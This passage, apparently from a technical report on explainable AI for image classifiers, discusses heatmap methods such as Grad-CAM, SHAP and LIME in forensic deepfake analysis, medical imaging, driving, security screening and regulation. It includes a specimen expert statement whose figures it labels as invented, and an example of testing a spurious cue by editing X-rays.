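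The probability that the photograph is fake also depends on the other evidence, such as how easily a suspect could have made the picture and whether a second photographer recorded the same scene. The court multiplies the odds of a fake based on that evidence by the likelihood ratio of 20. If the odds were even, they become 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If they were 1 to 100, they become 20 to 100, a probability of 17%.

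The ratio is also uncertain. Only 12 genuine photographs fell into the range, and chance alone could easily have produced 7 or 20. Allowing for this gives a ratio between roughly 11 and 39. A larger problem is that the test pictures may not match the case. Van Lierop and colleagues report that the best detectors are almost perfect on the generators they were trained on, but their accuracy on others ranges from 70% to 100%, and in casework the generator is almost always unknown. If only 60 of 1,000 fakes from an unfamiliar generator scored in the same range, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. Only about a fifth of the studies in the review tested the effects of compression, blurring and similar changes, and researchers often overlook screenshots.

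A heatmap cannot replace this calculation. The detector's SHAP values are 0.5 for the jawline and 0.3 for the mouth, and a genuine photograph with the same detector response would have the same values. To use the heatmap itself as evidence of forgery, an analyst would have to measure how often such a map occurs for fakes and for genuine photographs.

A heatmap can show that the likelihood ratio doesn't apply. For example, if most of the score came from a news channel's logo, and none of the test photographs had a logo, the analyst would have to remove the logo and run the detector again, or repeat the validation with photographs that have logos.

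### What a court report has to contain

A second expert should be able to reproduce the heatmap from the report. They need the original file, the detector and its version, and the explanation method and its software version. They also need to know whether the method explained a logit or a probability, and which settings were used. For LIME or SHAP, the settings include the image regions, baseline, number of altered copies and random seed. For Grad-CAM, they include the layer and the treatment of negative values. The report should also give the colour scale for any heatmap.

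The report should give the results of tests on this detector, including any that went badly. The handwriting study shows why results from another network are not enough. The report should also state what the map doesn't show, since people readily take a highlight on the face as confirmation that the face is fake.

In the United States, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to meet the Rule 702 standard for expert testimony, including sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal may since have become law, which is worth checking before preparing a report for a federal court.

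The 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends likelihood ratios. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires laboratories to validate the methods they use for the activities it covers. A heatmap alone would not satisfy either document because it contains no error rates.

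### A specimen statement

The following statement is for the invented fake-face detector and the disputed photograph. Its numbers are invented too. A real statement would also identify the file, the software and the examiner.

> The examiner ran the detector on the original file and obtained a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not the probability that the photograph is fake. In the examiner's earlier test of the same detector version on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine photographs of similar size and compression, 240 fake and 12 genuine photographs scored between 0.85 and 0.95. A score in this range is therefore about 20 times more likely if the photograph is fake than if it is genuine. This likelihood ratio could reasonably lie anywhere between 11 and 39 because so few genuine photographs scored in the range, and it may be lower if the photograph comes from a generator that the test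 did not include. To find out which parts of the photograph the score depended on, the examiner divided it by hand into mouth, jawline and background, and calculated exact Shapley values from all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions. With hidden regions replaced by grey, the jawline contributed 0.5 to the score, the mouth 0.3 and the background 0. With blurring instead, the values were 0.35, 0.15 and 0. The calculation uses no random numbers, so another examiner with the same regions should obtain the same results. The examiner also covered one region at a time with grey. The score fell from 0.9 to 0.3 without the jawline and to 0.5 without the mouth, and did not change without the background. Covering the same regions in 100 genuine photographs did not raise their scores, so the detector does not appear to mistake grey patches for signs of forgery. The Shapley values and covering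 results describe how the detector reached its score, but they do not show that anyone altered the jawline or the mouth, and a genuine photograph could produce the same values. The examiner did not use them to calculate the likelihood ratio.

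## Use in medical imaging, driving and security screening

A faulty image classifier can miss a tumour, a pedestrian or a bomb. So far, the main users of heatmaps in these fields have been researchers and developers checking their own networks. Far fewer studies test whether the maps help the doctors, drivers or guards who would act on them.

### Which methods researchers choose

Several recent reviews count the explanation methods used in medical work. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of teeth and jaws, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of scans such as CT and MRI. Both looked for studies that use explanations. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* and *A systematic review of machine learning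 approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* also include studies that don't. Many of the 36 studies in *Explainable AI in healthcare* don't use images.

| Field | Studies | With an explanation | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 61 | 61 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Three-dimensional scans | 32 | Nearly all | 21, with its relatives | 2 | At least 1 |
| Photographs for oral cancer | 127 | 47 | 31 | 3 | 1 |
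| MRI of brain tumours | 213 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Healthcare in general | 36 | 36 | About 12 | About 21 | About 11 |

The counts of explanation methods for brain tumours are incomplete because the review's table lists a method for only seven studies. Most studies of oral cancer and brain tumours used no explanation method.

Grad-CAM is clearly the most common choice for images, while SHAP leads in the general review. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* finds the same division, with Grad-CAM used for imaging and SHAP and LIME for tables of patient data. In driving research, by contrast, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Type Before Quality* that SHAP is the most frequent method in the 84 papers that Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*. This may be because driving software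 also works with speeds, distances and planned paths, which suit SHAP better than Grad-CAM.

Convenience explains much of Grad-CAM's lead. Bhati and colleagues attribute the lead to broad software support and compatibility with convolutional networks. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* adds that users don't have to change the network. These explanations are opinions, since nobody asked the researchers why they chose the method, but the lack of testing supports them. None of the 61 dental studies tested faithfulness, and only four of the 32 studies of three-dimensional scans measured the quality of their explanations. Few of these researchers can therefore have chosen Grad-CAM because it proved more faithful on their own network.

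Grad-CAM is convenient, but its maps are coarse, so a small lesion in a three-dimensional scan may fill only a few cells. Relevance propagation, the second most common method for these scans with five studies, returns values at the scan's full resolution. Of the 30 studies whose networks processed a whole volume, 29 showed the explanation mainly as flat slices, which makes it hard to judge how far a highlighted area extends.

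### Two comparisons on mammograms

In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, Balve and Hendrix (2024) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on a small network with three convolutional layers that classifies breast X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. They used 316 images from the MIAS collection and cropped the abnormal ones to the lesion.

| | Grad-CAM | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
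|---|---|---|---|
| Time per picture | 0.29 s | 4.48 s | 50.5 s |
| Repeated runs | Identical | Slightly different | Very different |
| What the map covered | Most of the lesion | Important edges of the lesion | Parts of the lesion |

Balve and Hendrix preferred Grad-CAM for its speed and for the shapes in its maps. These were mostly round or oval for benign predictions and irregular for malignant ones, as doctors would expect of the lesions themselves. Maps for normal tissue had no distinct pattern.

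Balve and Hendrix's comparison is weaker support for Grad-CAM than it seems. They judged the maps by eye, without radiologists, and compared the three methods closely on only one benign and one malignant picture. They assessed only localisation, not faithfulness. Using a small network also gave Grad-CAM an advantage. The network's last convolutional layer has a 53 by 53 grid, compared with 7 by 7 in a ResNet-50, so the maps could follow a lesion's outline far better than they usually can.

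The network recognised 90% of the normal pictures but only 48% of the malignant ones, which matter most. Normal tissue may be easier to recognise, but the cropping could also have helped. Balve and Hendrix cut normal pictures from the centre of the breast and abnormal ones around the lesion, then resized them all. A network could learn to tell these crops apart by their position or magnification, and a neat highlight on a lesion would not rule this out.

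In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan found little agreement among LIME, RISE and SHAP. Their network classified mammograms as benign or malignant with 96.4% accuracy on 56 test images. For each image, they took the same number of top-ranked pixels from each method and counted how many each pair of methods shared. The average overlap was 28% for LIME and RISE, 25% for LIME and SHAP, and 22% for RISE and SHAP.

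Two radiologists scored the maps for ten pictures from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement), and gave no map a 3.

| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, average | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Second radiologist, average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

RISE did best only for the first radiologist, although Rafferty and colleagues concluded that it did best overall. Both radiologists objected that the maps marked fragments of a tumour and many irrelevant areas, but left out features they use themselves, such as the margin of a mass and the density of the tissue.

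### Is the heatmap wrong, or the classifier?

Rafferty and colleagues assumed that the explanations were wrong because the network was highly accurate. But an accurate network can still rely on a spurious cue, as the horse classifier did, and a faithful map of that cue will differ from a radiologist's assessment. The mammograms came from two collections that look different. If one collection had a larger share of malignant cases, the network could have used those visual differences to predict malignancy.

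All three methods also highlighted the background in the same pictures, usually those with an unusually shaped breast. The network may have responded to the background or to the outline of the breast. But the medium values that RISE usually gave the background would be expected with any classifier, because darkening a black background changes nothing and RISE gives the average score even to regions without influence.

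*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven explanation methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn for ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. Grad-CAM also located a condition better when the network was more confident. This suggests that part of the poor overlap came from the networks, which may have had little good evidence to use in doubtful cases.

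*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and others, 2021) tested how well maps from eight methods picked out the pixels of a collapsed lung, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and a network trained to draw boxes scored 0.596. The specialised networks had learned from marked lesions and the classifiers had not, so the comparison mainly shows that hospitals are better off locating lesions with a network trained for that task.

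Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two training runs of the same network, which they call repeatability, and from two different networks. For most methods, the maps were less consistent than the outputs of the specialised networks. Here too, the maps may have differed because the networks being explained differed.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that appeared to recognise COVID-19 almost perfectly. The positive and negative X-rays in their training data came from different sources, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. These maps would have scored poorly against radiologists' outlines because they revealed a real fault in the classifiers.

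An analyst can tell the two explanations apart by covering first the lesion the radiologist marked, then the area the heatmap highlighted, and comparing the classifier's scores.

| Lesion covered | Highlighted area covered | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Score hardly changes | Score falls | The classifier relies on the wrong evidence |
| Score falls | Score hardly changes | The heatmap is wrong |
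| Score falls | Score falls | The classifier uses both areas |
| Score hardly changes | Score hardly changes | The evidence is elsewhere, or either area is enough |

Covering an unimportant area of the same size shows how much of any fall is due to the patch itself.

### What clinicians gain

Few studies test these explanations with doctors. In the dental review, clinicians or other experts examined the explanations in 28 of the 61 studies, and 16 included a structured test with human readers. Only one measured whether the clinicians trusted the explanations. Only two studies tested the classifier on images from another institution, so there is little evidence on whether the predictions or the maps would be reliable elsewhere.

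In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts who reviewed Grad-CAM maps of blood cells reported more trust in 86.7% of their evaluations, and in 74.7% of cases their own choice of important regions agreed strongly with the map. But more trust is an improvement only if the classifier is reliable, and the paper cautions that agreement with experts doesn't prove that the maps are faithful to the classifier. The maps were least reliable for overlapping cells, staining artefacts and unusual immature cells, which are the cases where doctors most need help.

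In an experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and others (2023) had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case notes and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A sound classifier raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased classifier lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its heatmaps marked irrelevant features, but most clinicians could not use this to avoid being misled.

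This result seems to contradict the experiments in which heatmaps helped people notice a biased classifier, but the tasks differ. Someone deciding whether to recommend a classifier can look for a pattern over many pictures, while a doctor with one patient has to decide whether one odd highlight is a reason to ignore the classifier's answer. Heatmaps are therefore better suited to checking a medical classifier before a hospital uses it than to checking each diagnosis.

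### Driving and aviation

Kuznietsov and colleagues write that explanations of driving software could help developers find faults, passengers learn how far to trust the vehicle, and investigators trace responsibility after an accident. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, heatmaps and SHAP have mainly served developers, who use them to build and verify models.

A pedestrian detector's most dangerous error is missing a person, and heatmaps are least helpful for misses because there is often very little to highlight, as the maps for missed cats and horses showed. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite research by Li and others, who found that detectors were more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. Finding such a bias requires comparing error rates between groups. A heatmap might then help explain a particular miss, but it could not show how common misses are.

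Accident analysis requires more than a list of important pixels. Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA derived 19 criteria from three vehicle safety standards and AMLAS, a guide to assuring the safety of machine learning. One criterion is that an explanation must provide a directed chain from a condition on the road to dangerous behaviour. They judged whether each type of explanation could meet each criterion in principle.

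| Type of explanation | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an estimate of how strong each effect is. Causal methods had the largest advantage in identifying hazards, investigating incidents and managing training data. They had no advantage in verifying a finished model, and the written reasoning did better than causal methods in developing a model.

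Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to how the researchers interpreted the standards. They took "causal" in its strict statistical sense, and they acknowledge that another reading would favour the causal methods less. They also class SHAP as a method that finds only associations. This is too simple for images, because hiding regions of an image is an experiment on the classifier, though not on what happened on the road. An investigator can't tell from a SHAP value for a patch of windscreen glare whether the low sun caused the car to swerve.

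A high score in the table doesn't make an explanation correct either. Priyadershi and colleagues tested three of the methods on 1,996 driving clips that they had altered in seven ways, such as adding fog, rain or brightness. SHAP placed the real alteration among its top five factors in 52.9% of the failures they checked. They applied SHAP to a model that reproduced only about 12% of the variation in the car's deviation from its path, which partly accounts for the weak result. The causal model connected only three of the seven alterations to the car's path. Directly comparing altered and unaltered clips worked better than either method for finding out whether an alteration mattered, and showed an effect for all seven.

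The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for developers and accident investigators from explanations for crews during a flight. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the agency expects explanations for crews to suit the user and the time available. A pilot who has seconds to react needs a warning or an instruction. A heatmap of the runway would mostly be distracting, though an engineer on the ground could still find it useful.

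### Screening for weapons and explosive belts

One of the better-documented uses in security is in a radar system that scans people for weapons under their clothes as they walk past. Baqué, Vignaud and colleagues (2023) describe it in *MIC* (Microwave Imaging Curtain). The system turns each radar image into a 120-by-100-pixel picture with two values per pixel, reflection strength and distance. A convolutional network then sorts the pictures into classes such as automatic rifle, small gun, explosive belt and harmless object.

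Baqué and colleagues used LIME and Grad-CAM while developing the network. They compared the highlighted regions with the known positions of the objects to judge whether the network was trustworthy, and report that this helped them improve it. The maps suggested that the network recognised an explosive belt mainly from a change in the usual reflection from the belly, which the belt masks, and from scattered pieces of metal. Baqué and colleagues don't report using the maps in live screening or measuring the maps' faithfulness.

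The system scanned 550 volunteers at a metro station in Rome in May 2022 and was right about 95% of the time. It confused explosive belts with backpacks worn on the front, an error that fits the explanation well because such backpacks also hide the belly and may contain metal. A developer could have used the heatmaps to predict this confusion and added front-worn backpacks to the training data.

In an early test with 20 people, the network was right 95.8% of the time when pictures of the same people appeared in both training and test data, but only about 65% of the time on people it had not seen. The heatmaps could not reveal this problem, because a highlight on the belly looks the same whether the network has learned what a belt does to the reflection or what a particular volunteer's belly looks like. Some of the volunteers in Rome had also appeared in the training data. Baqué and colleagues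 later retrained the network, using separate groups of people for training and testing, and confirmed an accuracy of about 95% for the larger threats when each decision used two successive images.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules requires a heatmap. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation, in three articles that apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

- **Article 13** requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions have to cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output.
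- **Article 14** requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

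A heatmap can help fulfil the first two duties, but not alone, since it contains no error rates. It may work against Article 14 if it leads people to accept wrong labels. A provider who includes heatmaps should therefore explain how to read them, when they fail and how well they did in tests on that classifier. A heatmap alone does not satisfy Article 86, which entitles the person to know how the output affected the decision.

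An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for law enforcement and border control, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, so a patient whose scan a classifier has misread usually can't rely on it. Article 86 is also in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its starting date needs checking in the amended text.

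Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the EU has to take their requirements into account when it writes the separate rules for those vehicles. A weapons detector in a metro station may not be on either of the Act's high-risk lists, because it looks for objects and does not identify people or assess their behaviour.

Technical standards also leave the choice of method open. ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes ways to make AI systems explainable to different groups of people but sets no minimum score for heatmaps. For road vehicles, Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that no standard explicitly addressed AI that learns from data. ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of this gap. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, it treats explainability as relevant to safety and requires an analysis of how faults lead to errors,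 which a heatmap can support but not replace.

In June 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint transparency principles for medical devices. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and to explain its logic where possible. A manufacturer could follow these principles without providing a heatmap, and providing only a heatmap would not be enough.

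### Confirming a spurious cue by editing it

In most of these fields, the best-supported use of a heatmap is to raise a suspicion that someone then tests. Suppose a hospital is checking a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Many of the training images with pneumonia came from one ward, where staff place a small metal letter in the upper corner. If a heatmap highlights the letter, the hospital can test whether the classifier relies on it.

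An analyst can run Grad-CAM on a few hundred test chest X-rays and group the maps by similarity. If the maps in one group highlight an upper corner where the original X-rays show a metal letter, the analyst can then test whether the letter itself makes the classifier more likely to report pneumonia.

The test requires both removing and adding the letter, as with the horse tag. The analyst removes the letter from 200 X-rays that show pneumonia and fills the gap to match its surroundings, then pastes a letter into 200 healthy X-rays that lack one. Each set also gets a control edit of the same size that neither adds nor removes a letter, to check that the classifier isn't just reacting to signs of editing.

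| Pictures | Version | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with pneumonia and a letter | Original | 10 (5%) |
| | Letter removed | 70 (35%) |
| | Patch removed from another corner | 12 (6%) |
| 200 healthy, without a letter | Original | 10 (5%) |
| | Letter pasted in | 66 (33%) |
| | Plain square pasted in the same place | 13 (6.5%) |

Removing the letter raises the error rate by 30 percentage points, while the control edit raises it by 1 point. Each edited picture has an original, so the analyst can also count the answers that changed. Removing the letter changed 62 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If the letter made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split of 62 to 2 would be practically impossible.

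The result also shows how much the classifier relies on the letter, which the heatmap could not. The classifier still finds pneumonia in 130 of the 200 pictures without the letter, so it must use other evidence. The analyst can cover the lungs to test whether they contain that evidence.

To repair the classifier, the developers can remove the letters from all the training pictures, retrain it and test again whether adding or removing a letter changes the error rate. If it doesn't, the new network doesn't depend on the letters. It may still use another shortcut, as several were available to the COVID-19 classifiers. New heatmaps can show a shortcut with a fixed place in the picture. For one that covers the whole picture, such as the contrast of one ward's X-ray machine, the developers need to change the contrast directly or test the classifier on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of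 the training data.
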